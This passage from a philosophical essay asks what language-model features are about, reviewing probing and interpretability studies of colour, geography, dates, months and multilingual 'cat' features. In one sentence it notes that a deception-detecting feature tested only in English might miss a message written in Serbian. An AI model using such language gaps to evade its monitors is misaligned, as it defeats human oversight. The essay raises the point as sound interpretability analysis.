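All the arguments from training assume that a model's history matters to what its features are about. Suppose a faulty disk fills a file with random numbers that happen to match the weights of a fine-tuned model exactly. A model run from this file would give the same answers, and the same "cat" feature would be active on the same passages. But no training selected its states for anything, so on a teleosemantic theory the feature would have no content.

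The file is in the same position as the toad assembled by chance, or Donald Davidson's Swampman, a man's double made by lightning. Shea's answer is that such copies gain content as they learn, and Landau and Keren suggest that this may carry over to language models. That answer helps less with the file, because a language model's weights ordinarily don't change in use, so someone would have to train it further. But Shea also counts a system's own persistence, so perhaps the file would gain content if people kept it because its answers turned out to be useful.

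A less far-fetched case is a bigger problem for the argument from fine-tuning. Suppose pre-training alone happened to produce the exact weights that another model reached only after human feedback. On Williams's account, the two models have different tasks. If Poland moved its capital, the answer "Warsaw" would be a success for one model and a failure for the other, even though both computed it in exactly the same way.

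Whether that is a defect depends on what we want content to explain. We can predict what either network will output next from its weights and input, without knowing its history. But we may also want to know why a network is right as often as it is. The fine-tuned model is right that often partly because raters favoured true responses and training made them more probable. The random file's answers are right by coincidence, however fully we describe its weights. An ordinary copy of a trained model differs from the random file because its weights result from the original's training.

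Random weights would almost certainly not produce fluent English, so weights that do are very strong evidence that the model was trained. They are much weaker evidence about which responses the raters preferred or whether the raters checked the facts. Many developers publish a model's weights without its training data or the instructions they gave to raters. On a history-based theory, an analyst who has only the weights lacks some of the facts that determine what the features are about.

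## Measurements of colours, places and dates inside language models

An analyst who has a model's weights but knows nothing about its training can still measure how its internal states are arranged relative to one another. A model's state for "red" might be closer to its state for "orange" than to its state for "blue", just as red looks more like orange than like blue. That would be a structural correspondence, like the one between a rat's hippocampus and the rat's surroundings. Researchers have looked for such correspondences in models trained only on text, often using colours, places and dates because the structure of each is well measured.

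### Comparing tables of distances

Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, turns each set of items into a table of pairwise distances and then compares the tables. In the invented numbers below, one column shows how different two colours look to people, and the other shows how far apart a model's states for the two colour words are.

| Pair | Difference in appearance | Distance between the model's states |
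|---|---|---|
| red, orange | 30 | 0.2 |
| green, blue | 60 | 0.6 |
| orange, green | 80 | 0.3 |
| red, blue | 100 | 0.8 |
| red, green | 110 | 0.7 |
| orange, blue | 120 | 0.9 |

The columns use different units, so the method compares only their order. Six pairs allow 15 comparisons, such as whether red is closer to orange than green is to blue. The columns agree on 13 of these and disagree on two. Kendall's τ, the usual score, is the agreements minus the disagreements, divided by the number of comparisons:

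τ = (13 − 2) / 15 ≈ 0.73.

It is 1 if the two orders are the same, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared human and model data on 18 common English colour words. They used a study in which 51 people named each of 330 colour chips. They located the chips in CIELAB, a colour space with three coordinates (lightness, red to green, and blue to yellow) in which distances correspond to how different two colours look, and gave each word the average position of the chips people had called by that name. They then took the internal states that the words produced in BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, which were trained on text to fill in missing words or spot substituted ones. They gave the models the words alone, in sentences from the web, and in sentences that differed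 only in the colour word.

In the sentences that differed only in the colour word, BERT's best layer scored a τ of 0.24 and its layers averaged 0.19. When the team shuffled the colours, the agreement was no longer statistically significant, so the match is unlikely to be luck. But it is modest, since a τ of 0.24 means that the two tables agree on about 62% of comparisons. Most of the agreement seems to come from broad groups of similar colours, not from a consistent order within the groups.

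CIELAB describes how colours look to people, not the physical light. By wavelength, violet is nearer to blue-green than to orange, and pink has no single wavelength. But in both CIELAB and BERT, violet's nearest neighbours include pink and orange, and aqua is among the colours farthest from it. This suggests that BERT's colour states resemble colours as people see them more than the light that reaches the eye.

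### Reading a coordinate from internal activity

The other method is the linear probe, which can sort passages into two groups or predict a quantity such as latitude. Suppose a single number x summarises a model's activity for each city, and a probe trained on other cities has learned to predict latitude as 10x + 5.

| City | Activity x | Predicted latitude | True latitude | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
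| Oslo | 4.5 | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| Paris | 5.0 | 55 | 49 | 6 |
| Cairo | 2.1 | 26 | 30 | 4 |
| Nairobi | 0.0 | 5 | −1 | 6 |

The usual score compares these errors with the errors we would make by guessing the average latitude, 34.5, for every city:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where yᵢ is a city's true latitude, ŷᵢ is the prediction and ȳ is the average. The probe's squared errors add up to 188 and those of the constant guess to 2,141, so R² = 1 − 188/2,141 ≈ 0.91. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than the constant guess scores 0. Even at 0.91, this probe puts Oslo about 1,100 kilometres too far south.

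A real network's activity has thousands of dimensions, so a probe on it has thousands of weights. With 8,000 weights, a probe could probably match the latitudes of 1,000 cities exactly, and their telephone codes just as well. Researchers therefore score probes on examples they weren't trained on. They may also train a second probe on shuffled labels and subtract its score. Abdou and colleagues did this when they predicted CIELAB coordinates from language models' states, and BERT's score after the subtraction was as high as 0.76.

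Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, probed Meta's Llama-2 models on a much larger scale. They used the pretrained models without further training. They ran the name of each place, person, work or news event through the model, saved the activity at the name's last token, and trained probes to predict a location or date from it. The table gives their results for the largest model, which has 70 billion weights.

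| Names | Number | What the probe predicts | R² on new names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | latitude and longitude | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | latitude and longitude | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | latitude and longitude | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | release date | 0.885 |
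| News headlines | 28,389 | publication date | 0.746 |

Nonlinear probes barely improved on these scores. Smaller models did worse, and the scores rose through the first half of a model's layers before levelling off. Gurnee and Tegmark also cite Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, who found the structure of colours and spatial concepts in language models.

They raise a serious objection to their own result. The model might have no map, only a separate feature for each country. A probe could then learn to add 47 degrees whenever the "France" feature was active and 1 degree whenever the "Kenya" feature was, placing every town at the centre of its country. This would give a high R² even though the geography was in the probe and not in the model.

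Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out, then used them to predict the locations of places in that country. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own predicted position was. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the share was 0.071 when the training data included other places in the same country and 0.164 when it did not. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself has the spatial structure, because the model could instead have features for regions larger or smaller than countries. Date probes were less affected, with the error rising only from 0.115 to 0.119 when a whole century of historical figures was left out.

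"Language Models Represent Space and Time" also reports single neurons that respond to where or when something is, which are harder to explain as an artifact of the probe. But a probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe extracts.

### Whether the model mirrors the world or the text

Williams points out that even if a model's colour states match the colours, the match could be a side effect. People talk about similar colours in similar ways, so the statistics of colour words may match the colours. If the model's states match those statistics, they will match the colours too, even if the model uses only their match with the text. This explanation only requires the model to capture how some important words go together, not to have memorised its training text.

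Coelho Mollo and Millière connect the way language models learn to the distributional hypothesis, the idea from 1950s linguistics that we can infer a word's meaning from the contexts where it appears.

Abdou and colleagues also directly tested how well simple word counts match the colours. For each colour word, they calculated how much more often than chance it appeared near every other word in a large sample of web pages, which requires no neural network. Counts within three words of the colour word gave a τ of 0.17, and word vectors from fastText, a simple program, gave 0.23. BERT's best score for words in sentences was 0.26. On the probe measure, the counts scored between 0.70 and 0.72. The language models therefore did somewhat better than counting, but counting accounted for most of the result.

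The mistakes also suggest that the models depend on how people use colour words. Words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", matched the colours less well than words that describe a wide variety of things. These phrases don't change how the colours look, so the difference must come from the text.

It doesn't follow that the states are about the text. Someone wearing yellow-tinted glasses makes mistakes that depend on the tint, but still sees the objects in front of them. Abdou and colleagues also cite studies in which people blind from birth had a striking grasp of which colours are alike. These people presumably learned much of it from what others said, and we would still say their beliefs are about colours.

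Evidence that text encodes the locations of places is older than language models. Gurnee and Tegmark cite a 2009 study by Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan, among others, that recovered rough relative positions of cities from simple measures such as how often their names occur together. They note that these studies covered a few hundred well-known cities at most and found fairly weak correlations. In 2012, Louwerse and Nick Benesh reported that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle Earth. Tolkien invented that geography, so a good map inside a model is not enough to show that the mapped place exists.

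Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, build this worry into their definition of a world model. Roughly, a network has learned one only if an equally simple method couldn't recover the same structure from the network's input. Word counts already contain a rough map, so they conclude that Gurnee and Tegmark would need to do more to show that Llama-2 learned a world model.

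The verdict depends on whether the input is the prompt or the whole training text. The name "Lusaka" in a prompt doesn't contain a latitude, so the model's weights must supply it, though the training text already contained the map. Li and colleagues' definition is a sensible way to decide how much the network itself contributes. But it wouldn't settle what a state is about, since a state can be about something that is very easy to read from the input.

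### Why months form a circle

Work from 2026 goes further and derives some of these shapes from word counts alone. Several groups had found that language models arrange the months in a circle and historical years along a curve. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from a table with an entry for each pair of words i and j:

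M(i, j) = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)],

where Pᵢ is how often word i occurs and Pᵢⱼ is how often the two words occur near each other. The entry is 0 if they appear together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they appear together more often. Simple word-embedding programs, which give each word one fixed vector, learn vectors whose products approximately reproduce this table.

Suppose that the entry for two months depends only on how many months apart they are, so that January and February have the same entry as July and August. Now place month m at the point

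a × (cos(2πm/12), sin(2πm/12)),

which puts the twelve months evenly around a circle of radius a. The product of the vectors for months m and n is

a² [cos(2πm/12) cos(2πn/12) + sin(2πm/12) sin(2πn/12)] = a² cos(2π(m − n)/12),

which also depends only on the number of months between them. So a circle naturally produces a table of this kind. If the entries vary with the gap in a more complicated way, the vectors need further circles that go round two, three or more times a year. Karkada and colleagues show that when the entries fall off exponentially with the gap, as they roughly do in real text, the faster circles are smaller, so the yearly one dominates. The same reasoning turns a sequence with two ends, such as a list of years, into an open, rippled curve.

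They also prove that a linear probe can recover positions from vectors like these, and they bound its error. In the simplest case, with very many words spaced evenly along a repeating sequence, ten directions are enough for an R² of at least 0.86. For positions on a map, the error falls more slowly as the number of directions grows. We should therefore expect a high R² for dates or places even if a model had learned only which words occur together. The proofs apply to word-embedding programs, not language models, but the predicted shapes matched the internal states of language models well.

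The months still formed a circle after Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences of two months from the Wikipedia counts. They attribute this to hundreds of other words that are seasonal. "Ski" appears with December more often than with August, and "beach" does the reverse, so each month's position can be reconstructed from the words it appears with. Number words such as "one" and "seventeen" aren't seasonal, and they didn't restore the circle.

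This result bears on the distality problem because Dretske's rule favours whatever many different routes have in common. Here the routes are the many seasonal words, which have the time of year in common, so the circle depends less on any particular wording than it first appeared to. But the common factor could also be the time of year as English-speaking writers usually describe it; in text written by Australians, for example, "ski" would go with July.

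Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, repeated the month analysis on a smaller, 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia. The gap between two months accounted for 87% of the variation in the table. Neighbouring months were typically 31 degrees apart on the circle, compared with 30 degrees if they were evenly spaced.

They then extended the theory to chords. In 371 chorales by Bach, they counted how often each of the 24 major and minor chords occurred near each of the others, and the resulting vectors formed the circle of fifths, a standard diagram in music theory. The chords in a chorale don't describe anything in the way that a sentence about January describes January. So an orderly shape can come from the habits of the people who produced a sequence, even when the sequence doesn't describe anything.

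Storan and colleagues' last case is the night sky. Earlier in 2026, Aleksandr Berdnikov and Yevgeny Liokumovich asked language models which stars and constellations are near each other in the sky, and found that the models' states for 188 of them lay on a sphere, which needs only three directions. Storan and colleagues' theory predicts that, if similarity depends only on the angle between two objects, there should be five more directions that vary faster across the sky, then another seven. They found this pattern in five of the seven models. Any measure of similarity that depends on angle would produce the pattern, however the model acquired that measure, so the result supports their theory about shape more than their claim that the shape comes from word counts.

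In Mistral Large 2, the positions of objects in the sky matched their real positions with an average score of 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match and shuffled objects gave 0.12. The researchers tested word counts from four stargazing guides as a possible source of this match. The counts scored 0.55, against 0.22 for shuffled objects. The researchers estimate that 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind would close the gap, an amount a large model could plausibly have received. But they chose the four guides from 24 astronomy books because the guides' word counts already correlated with the real angles, so some match was guaranteed. About one book in 24 would pass this selection test by chance. In the general Wikipedia sample, which is 130 times larger, the counts had no detectable relation to the sky.

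The sphere, like the colour result, matches how things appear to people. Two stars that look side by side from Earth can be hundreds of light years apart. However, the researchers asked about nearness in the sky, and that question may have drawn out the spherical arrangement.

### Newman's objection

Even a perfect correspondence wouldn't show what a state is about, because correspondences are too easy to find. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman made this point against Bertrand Russell, who had argued that science reveals only the structure of the physical world.

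Suppose a model has three internal states, A, B and C, in decreasing order of activity, and we pair them respectively with a spoon, last Tuesday and the planet Neptune. We say that one of these things "outranks" another if the state paired with it is more active. The spoon then outranks last Tuesday, and last Tuesday outranks Neptune. The order of the things now matches the order of the states, though we used no fact about the things except that there were three of them. If such a correspondence were enough for content, the states would be about these three things and about any other three things.

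When researchers compare a model's states with real latitudes, they in practice allow only relations that hold without our inventing them, such as being north of something. This restriction rules out outranking, but it doesn't settle what the states are about, because many real structures have the same shape. Cities in order of latitude, kings in order of birth and houses in order of price all form a line. The twelve months form a cycle, and so do the twelve notes of an octave, which is why the same mathematics covers Storan and colleagues' months and chords. A circle of twelve states corresponds to both. The circle also looks the same if we turn it by one place, so its shape doesn't determine which state goes with January.

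Researchers avoid this problem by using words to fix the pairing. They pair a state with January because the word "January" produces it, and then check whether the other relations fit. Abdou and colleagues even built the colour side of their comparison from the names people gave to colour chips. Using words makes the test far harder to pass by accident, but it means that English speakers supplied the pairing. It also connects the state to the pattern of use of the word "January" just as firmly as to the month. A milder form of Newman's objection therefore still applies, because two real structures both fit and we can't choose between them by measuring the fit.

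Williams imagines that distances in a frog's brain happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Nobody would say that the frog represents asteroids, because the match doesn't help explain how the frog catches flies. So he follows Shea in accepting only an exploited correspondence, one that the system uses to succeed. Testing for that requires changing the states, not just measuring them.

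### What further measurements could show

Measurement can still rule out some explanations. Tests with shuffled labels and new examples have already made coincidence a poor explanation for the colour, place and date results. The explanation from text has two versions, and we can learn much more from measurement about the narrow one, on which a model's states reflect only which words occur near each other.

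Vladivostok would make a good test case because it is in Russia, and text about it probably mentions Moscow often, but it is much closer to Seoul and Tokyo. If a model's state for Vladivostok were nearer to its states for European Russian cities, or placed it in the middle of Russia, that would favour word counts or a bare "Russia" feature as the explanation. If the model placed Vladivostok on the Sea of Japan and counts from the same training text did not, that would be evidence against the narrow version. The text must be the same because a larger sample also improves the counts, as Storan and colleagues' estimate suggests.

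Some evidence already goes against the narrow version. Karkada and colleagues found that when a prompt makes clear that "May" is the month and not the verb, the arrangement of the states for the months becomes more circular from one layer to the next. Fixed counts for each pair of words can't adapt to a sentence in this way.

On the broad version, the states reflect everything the text contains, including sentences such as "Vladivostok is near the border with North Korea". Greater accuracy can't refute this, because a model trained only on text must get its geography from text. An accurate map is equally compatible with a state about the places and a state about what people write about them. We can tell the two readings apart only when the writers are wrong or when we know what the model uses the state to do.

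If a model's states held each star's distance from Earth as well as its direction, they would match the arrangement of the stars in space, which nobody can see by looking up. That would make it less likely that the states are only about how the sky looks. But astronomers have published those distances, so the states could still be about what astronomers write.

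## Features that respond to the same subject in different languages and wordings

People write about cats in many languages, so researchers can test whether a feature depends on particular words. A feature about the word "cat" should be inactive on the French "chat" and the Chinese 猫. A feature about cats should be active on all three words, and so should a feature about human talk of cats.

### The opposite of "small"

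In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a sentence about the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese.

To trace how the model reached its answers, the team trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to stand in for the blocks of artificial neurons that process each token's vector separately after attention in each layer. A single neuron in these blocks usually responds to several unrelated things. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, the transcoder learns to predict the blocks' outputs from their inputs, using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. This let the team calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. They drew the contributions as a graph, removed the weak ones and grouped the remaining features by hand.

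The graphs for the three languages have much the same structure. In each, features for smallness and for opposites lead to features for largeness. Other features respond to signs of the language, such as an opening quotation mark in French text, and make a word in that language more probable.

The groups that the team considered multilingual contained 27 features. Of these, 20 (74%) were active on all three prompts, but only 10 (37%) affected the answer enough to stay in all three graphs. So the model doesn't do exactly the same thing in each language. Because the team was looking for multilingual features, even the 74% figure doesn't measure how much of the model is shared across languages.

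The team then suppressed the features for opposites in Haiku itself and activated synonym features they had found with an English prompt. The model answered with a synonym in the language of the prompt. They had to make the synonym features six times as active as in the English prompt, an unnatural strength, though the change began to work at about four times in every language. Replacing the features for smallness with features for heat made the model give the opposite of "hot", again in the language of the prompt.

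These are chosen examples, and the team says the method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. They therefore ran a broader test that needs no graphs. They collected paragraphs on many topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded every feature that was active anywhere in each version. If A and B are the sets of features for two versions, their overlap is

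J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It is 1 if the sets are the same and 0 if they have nothing in common. In the middle layers, translations overlapped much more than unrelated paragraphs did. Near the input and the output, most features were specific to a language.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model did. The difference was especially clear between Chinese and the two European languages. This is slightly surprising if models share features because sharing saves parameters, since a smaller model has fewer to spare. But a small model may learn too little Chinese to connect it with English.

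### Changing one thing at a time

A translation changes the words, the grammar and often the script at once. Serbian lets researchers change the script alone, because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters and can convert one into the other mechanically. The word for "cat" is "mačka" in Latin letters and "мачка" in Cyrillic. Karne (2026) reports in *One Language, Two Scripts* that Google's Gemma models split text in the two scripts into entirely different tokens.

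Karne took 30 sentences in two scripts and recorded which sparse-autoencoder features were active at the last token of each. Averaged over five Gemma models, the overlap in active features was 0.58 for the same sentence in both scripts and 0.28 for unrelated sentences in different scripts. Rewording a sentence in the same script gave an overlap of about 0.54, so changing the script changed the active features slightly less than rewording did. From the smallest model to the largest, the overlap between scripts rose from 0.50 to 0.65 for the same sentence and fell from 0.42 to 0.21 for unrelated sentences.

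*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026), a larger study, used 300 sentences from news, children's articles and travel guides, with professional translations and rewordings that native speakers checked. The table gives the average overlap across all the layers of the largest Gemma 3 model.

| Texts compared | What differs | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| A Serbian sentence in both scripts | script | 0.73 |
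| An English sentence and a rewording of it | wording | 0.63 |
| A sentence in Serbian and in Russian, both in Cyrillic | language | 0.50 |
| An English sentence and a reworded Russian version | script, language and wording | 0.39 |
| An English sentence and an unrelated Russian one | all of these, and the meaning | 0.13 |

If each text activated 15 features, which is typical for the autoencoders in this study, an overlap of 0.39 would mean the two texts shared about eight of them, and 0.13 would mean three or four. In the lower-middle layers, where the overlap between the English sentence and the reworded Russian one peaked at 0.57, those two sentences would share about 11.

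Features shared across languages are not necessarily about the sentences' subjects. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined the features that models shared most consistently while reasoning in six languages, and many of them had nothing to do with a subject. Several are active on the full stop or colon where the reasoning ends and the answer begins, and another is active on the word that introduces the answer, such as "is", "ist" or "es". Zhang, Yu and colleagues found evidence that models use the same internal circuit for a grammatical process that English and Chinese have in common. Such a circuit isn't specific to one language, but it isn't about anything outside language either.

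Karne therefore also tested individual features. He selected those that were active on both the English sentence and the reworded Russian version and whose automatic labels named a subject, then counted how often they were inactive on other versions of the same sentence. In a late layer, they were inactive on 7% of the English rewordings, 15% of the original Russian sentences, 26% of the Serbian sentences in Latin script and 35% of those in Cyrillic. One feature, labeled "Olympic athletes", was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian.

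The misses increase as the language or script gets rarer. English accounts for 40–45% of web pages in a large public collection, Russian for 6–7% and Serbian for less than 0.3%. Serbian is probably more common online in Latin script than in Cyrillic. Karne selected the features by their activity on English and Russian, which reduces the misses in those two languages. This selection doesn't explain the difference between the Serbian scripts, since he used neither to choose the features.

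Whether the misses are mistakes depends on what the feature is about. If it is about Olympic athletes, it should have been active on the Cyrillic sentence, because changing the alphabet doesn't change who the sentence is about. If it is about common ways of writing about Olympic athletes, it may be working correctly. Karne also points out that when a specific feature is inactive, a more general one may be active in its place. Either way, an alarm based on a "deception" feature tested only in English could miss a message in Serbian that it would catch in English.

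*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) seems to contradict the Serbian results. When text was converted from its usual script into Latin letters, the model used largely different sparse features for the two versions at every layer, and larger models also separated them. But these features were associated with particular languages, so we would least expect them to carry over. Karne adds that romanised text is mostly artificial and rare in training data, whereas Serbian speakers use both scripts. The two results are consistent if models learn to connect forms of writing that often appear in similar contexts in their training data, but not forms that merely correspond letter by letter.

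### Whether the shared features are English words

A feature might also be active in many languages because the model translates everything into English internally. The French "chat" and the Chinese 猫 would then both activate a feature for the English word "cat", which would still be about a word rather than an animal.

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2025) describes early evidence from Wendler and colleagues, who applied the "logit lens" to multilingual models in 2024. This method converts a vector from a middle layer into next-token probabilities, as though it had come from the last layer. When a model was about to answer in another language, its middle layers favoured English words before its later layers favoured the correct words. In 2025, Schut and colleagues also found that models favoured English whatever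 the language of the input.

To find out whether shared features need English, Harrasse and colleagues trained small models on mixtures of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. They then scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the five languages:

S = −Σ pₗ log pₗ / log 5,

where pₗ is the proportion of its activations that occurred in language l, in samples with equal amounts of each. A feature that is active in only one language scores 0, and one that is equally active in all five scores 1. In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output, whatever the mixture. A model that had received no English at all showed the same pattern, with a peak in the fifth and sixth layers. So models don't need English words as a meeting point, although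 a model trained mostly on English might still use them.

Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku's shared features for largeness have stronger direct effects on the English words "large" and "big" than on their equivalents in other languages, which depend more on additional language-specific features. They conclude that the middle layers are multilingual and that English is the default output. This would also explain the logit-lens results. If a feature for cats leads most directly to the English word "cat", a method that decodes the middle layers into words will produce "cat", even if the feature isn't about that word.

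The alphabet may matter in a similar way. According to *The Latin Substrate* (2026), models converting text between scripts pass through Latin-letter spellings internally, and changing as few as five attention heads can redirect the output to another script.

The way text is split into tokens limits what a model can share across languages and scripts. Harrasse and colleagues found that even a tokeniser trained on equal amounts of all five languages often cut Arabic words into small fragments, so the first few layers had to reassemble words before the model could connect them with anything else. Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues stress in *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024) that a model cannot perceive what a letter looks like. A reader who knows both alphabets can sound out "mačka" and "мачка" and notice that they are the same word, but the model has to learn this from how writers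 use the two forms or from text that states the connection.

### Cats, the word "cat" and being about to write it

Even within one language, a "cat" feature could be about the animal, be about the word, or prepare the model to write the word. Lindsey and colleagues find that paths through their graphs typically start with features for tokens and other simple properties of the input, continue through more abstract features, and end with features that are easiest to understand from the tokens they make more or less probable. On the token "small", some features concern size, while many others seem to respond only to the word. A "say large" feature is active just before the model produces a word for large.

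The table shows what three "cat" features would do at the end of each passage if they never made a mistake.

| Input | Cats | The word "cat" | About to write "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Le chat dort" (French for "The cat is sleeping") | active | inactive | inactive |
| "There are three letters in 'cat'" | inactive | active | inactive |
| "If you want a pet that purrs, get a" | active | inactive | active |

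Translating a passage shows whether a feature responds to the animal or to a particular word for it, but doesn't necessarily show whether the feature is preparing an output instead. Haiku's "say large" features are multilingual, and other features determine the language of the word. A feature that is active across languages might therefore represent what the model is about to write rather than what the passage is about. To tell these apart, an analyst has to check where in a passage the feature is active and how it affects the next token.

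The passages where a feature is active can give the wrong idea of what it does. Lindsey and colleagues often found late-layer features that are active just before a particular word but make that word less probable. One of them makes the model less likely to say "Austin" where "Austin" is the likely next word. An analyst who labelled it from the passages that activate it would probably call it "about to say Austin", which is nearly the opposite of what it does.

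The categories also overlap in real models. When Haiku writes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", features for "rabbit" become active at the line break, before the second line exists. These features may be for the word, since it has to rhyme, but they may also concern the animal. When researchers activated them at the line break in other poems, the model sometimes wrote about rabbits in other ways. One line ended with "a timid hare", and in another, pages "hop and bounce like a rabbit". A feature that only prepared the word "rabbit" wouldn't explain the hare, but this is only a hint, because it is one line and the researchers activated the features artificially.

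Word features can also respond to more than one exact token. The team's "green" feature is active on the word "green" in many contexts and on misspellings of it. This invariance across strings has more to do with spelling than with colour.

### Do languages count as separate routes?

Dretske's rule, which says that a state is about whatever the different routes to it have in common, seems to suit features active in several languages. Suppose an analyst takes equal amounts of English, French and Chinese text and finds 1,000 activations of a "cat" feature, 500 in English, 300 in French and 200 in Chinese, all on the ordinary word for a cat. The evenness score for these three languages would be 0.94 out of 1.

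No single word accounts for the feature. If it were about the English word "cat", half of its activations would be mistakes. The invented counts below also include cases where each candidate is present but the feature is inactive.

| Candidate | Activations it accounts for | Present with the feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
| "cat" | 500 | 0 |
| "chat" | 300 | 400, in English passages about conversations |
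| 猫 | 200 | 50, inside 熊猫, the Chinese word for "panda" |
| Any of the three | 1,000 | 450 |
| Cats as the topic | 1,000 | 0 |

The list of three words covers every activation, but it also covers "chat" when it means a conversation and 猫 in 熊猫 ("panda"), where the feature is inactive. Someone who thinks the feature is about words can fix this by counting "chat" only in French text and 猫 only outside 熊猫. The list then matches the activations exactly, as the topic does. But the person writing it has to know which uses of "chat" concern cats to decide what to include. This is a reason to consider the topic more natural, in Schulte's sense, though it doesn't show that the list is wrong.

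Dretske argued that an animal's state need not represent a list of proximal stimuli, because the animal can keep learning new routes to that state. The list of inputs that activate a language model's feature can also grow in at least two ways, by training the model on a new language or by defining a new word in the prompt. The list might otherwise seem as closed as the toad's, since the model's weights don't ordinarily change in use.

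The Serbian results are only indirect evidence about new languages, because the Gemma models had already been trained on some Serbian text. They do show that features chosen because they were active on English and Russian are also active on most of the Serbian versions, even though Serbian makes up a tiny share of web text. Harrasse and colleagues trained some of their models further, which strengthened shared features and connections that had been weak outside English. This suggests that more training in a language can build on existing features.

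A stronger test would use a language that was absent from the original training. Researchers would find the "cat" feature, train the model on the new language, and check whether the feature becomes active on the new word for cats. If it does, the case is equivalent to the rat that learns a smell. If the model forms a separate feature instead, the routes from the two languages don't meet at that feature, at least not yet. The new training text should exclude bilingual dictionaries and translations, because these would pair the new word with "cat", and someone who favours the list could then say that the training had simply added an entry.

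A definition in the prompt is easier to test. Suppose a story begins, "On this island, people call a cat a dorrin," and later mentions that the dorrin was asleep on the roof. Attention can carry information from the definition to the later word, so the "cat" feature could be active on "dorrin", even though no list of words made before the story would include it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* mentions a related case in real models, a feature for eyes that is active on descriptions of eyes in several languages and also on the colon in a typed smiling face. The colon stands for an eye only because of the characters around it.

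If "dorrin" did activate the feature, a fixed list of words would no longer account for it. We could add "any word that the passage equates with a word already listed", but this rule describes how people introduce words for cats, and we would need more rules for riddles, nicknames and faces made of punctuation. With these additions, the list would be a roundabout way of saying that the passage is talking about cats. The feature could then be about either cats or human talk of cats.

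### Where the routes meet

Sight and sound lead a kangaroo rat to the same state by separate routes, and the first thing that the two routes have in common is the snake. The routes from a cat to a multilingual feature are different:

cat → English writer's thought → "cat" → feature

cat → French writer's thought → "chat" → feature

cat → Chinese writer's thought → 猫 → feature

Every causal route from a cat to the feature passes through somebody thinking about cats. The first thing the routes share, counting outwards from the feature, is thoughts about cats, and the next is cats. Dretske's rule, as it applies to the rat, doesn't settle whether the feature is about the thoughts or the cats, because the rat's routes have no such shared stage between the sensations and the snake. Schulte prefers the more immediate of two equally natural causes, which would be the thoughts, and Neander prefers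 the more distant, which would be the cats.

One can argue that the writers' thoughts are not really a shared link. The English, French and Chinese writers are different people with different thoughts, which are alike in being about cats. We have to mention cats to describe the link anyway, so it seems simpler to say that the feature is about the cats themselves. I find this a fairly persuasive argument that cats are the more natural candidate. But the writers' thoughts have other things in common, such as leading people to use words in similar ways, so that "cat", "chat" and 猫 all tend to appear near words for purring, fur and mice.

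Williams and colleagues ask whether models represent entities in the real world or only syntactic and distributional properties of words. A feature that responds to the same subject in several languages could be representing either, because a word's place in a pattern of use can carry over from one language to another. If "cat" stands to "purr" in English text roughly as "chat" stands to "ronronner" in French, a feature could track that shared place, and so be about how people write without depending on any particular language. This similarity may even be how the model connected the languages in the first place.

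A feature that is equally active in English, French and Chinese is hard to attribute to the habits of one community, unlike the circle of months in English Wikipedia. This weakens one version of the claim that features are about text, but the feature could still reflect habits that all three communities share.

Writers in different languages also translate one another, read the same news and copy the same encyclopaedia articles, so their texts are not independent. In Lindsey and colleagues' test on paragraphs, the French and Chinese versions were Claude's translations, so they probably resembled the originals more closely than paragraphs by separate authors would have. Using translations helps hold the subject constant, but an overlap between them doesn't show that people who encountered cats separately would write about them in ways that lead to the same feature.

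Unicorns are the hardest case for the claim that the routes lead all the way to the animal. A model could easily form one feature that is active on "unicorn", the French "licorne", the Chinese 独角兽, and a story that describes the horn without naming the creature. Its routes would converge just as well as those of the "cat" feature. But no real unicorn caused the writers' thoughts, so the routes can meet only at what people have thought, drawn and written.

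A study of how the cat and unicorn features respond to different languages and rewordings might find no difference between them, and someone who knew only the results could not tell which animal exists. One could still hold that the features differ because they inherit their status from the words, since "cat" refers to an animal and "unicorn" is a failed attempt to refer to one. This position is consistent, but it does not depend on whether different languages and wordings activate the same feature.

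## Comparisons of models trained on text, on images and on both

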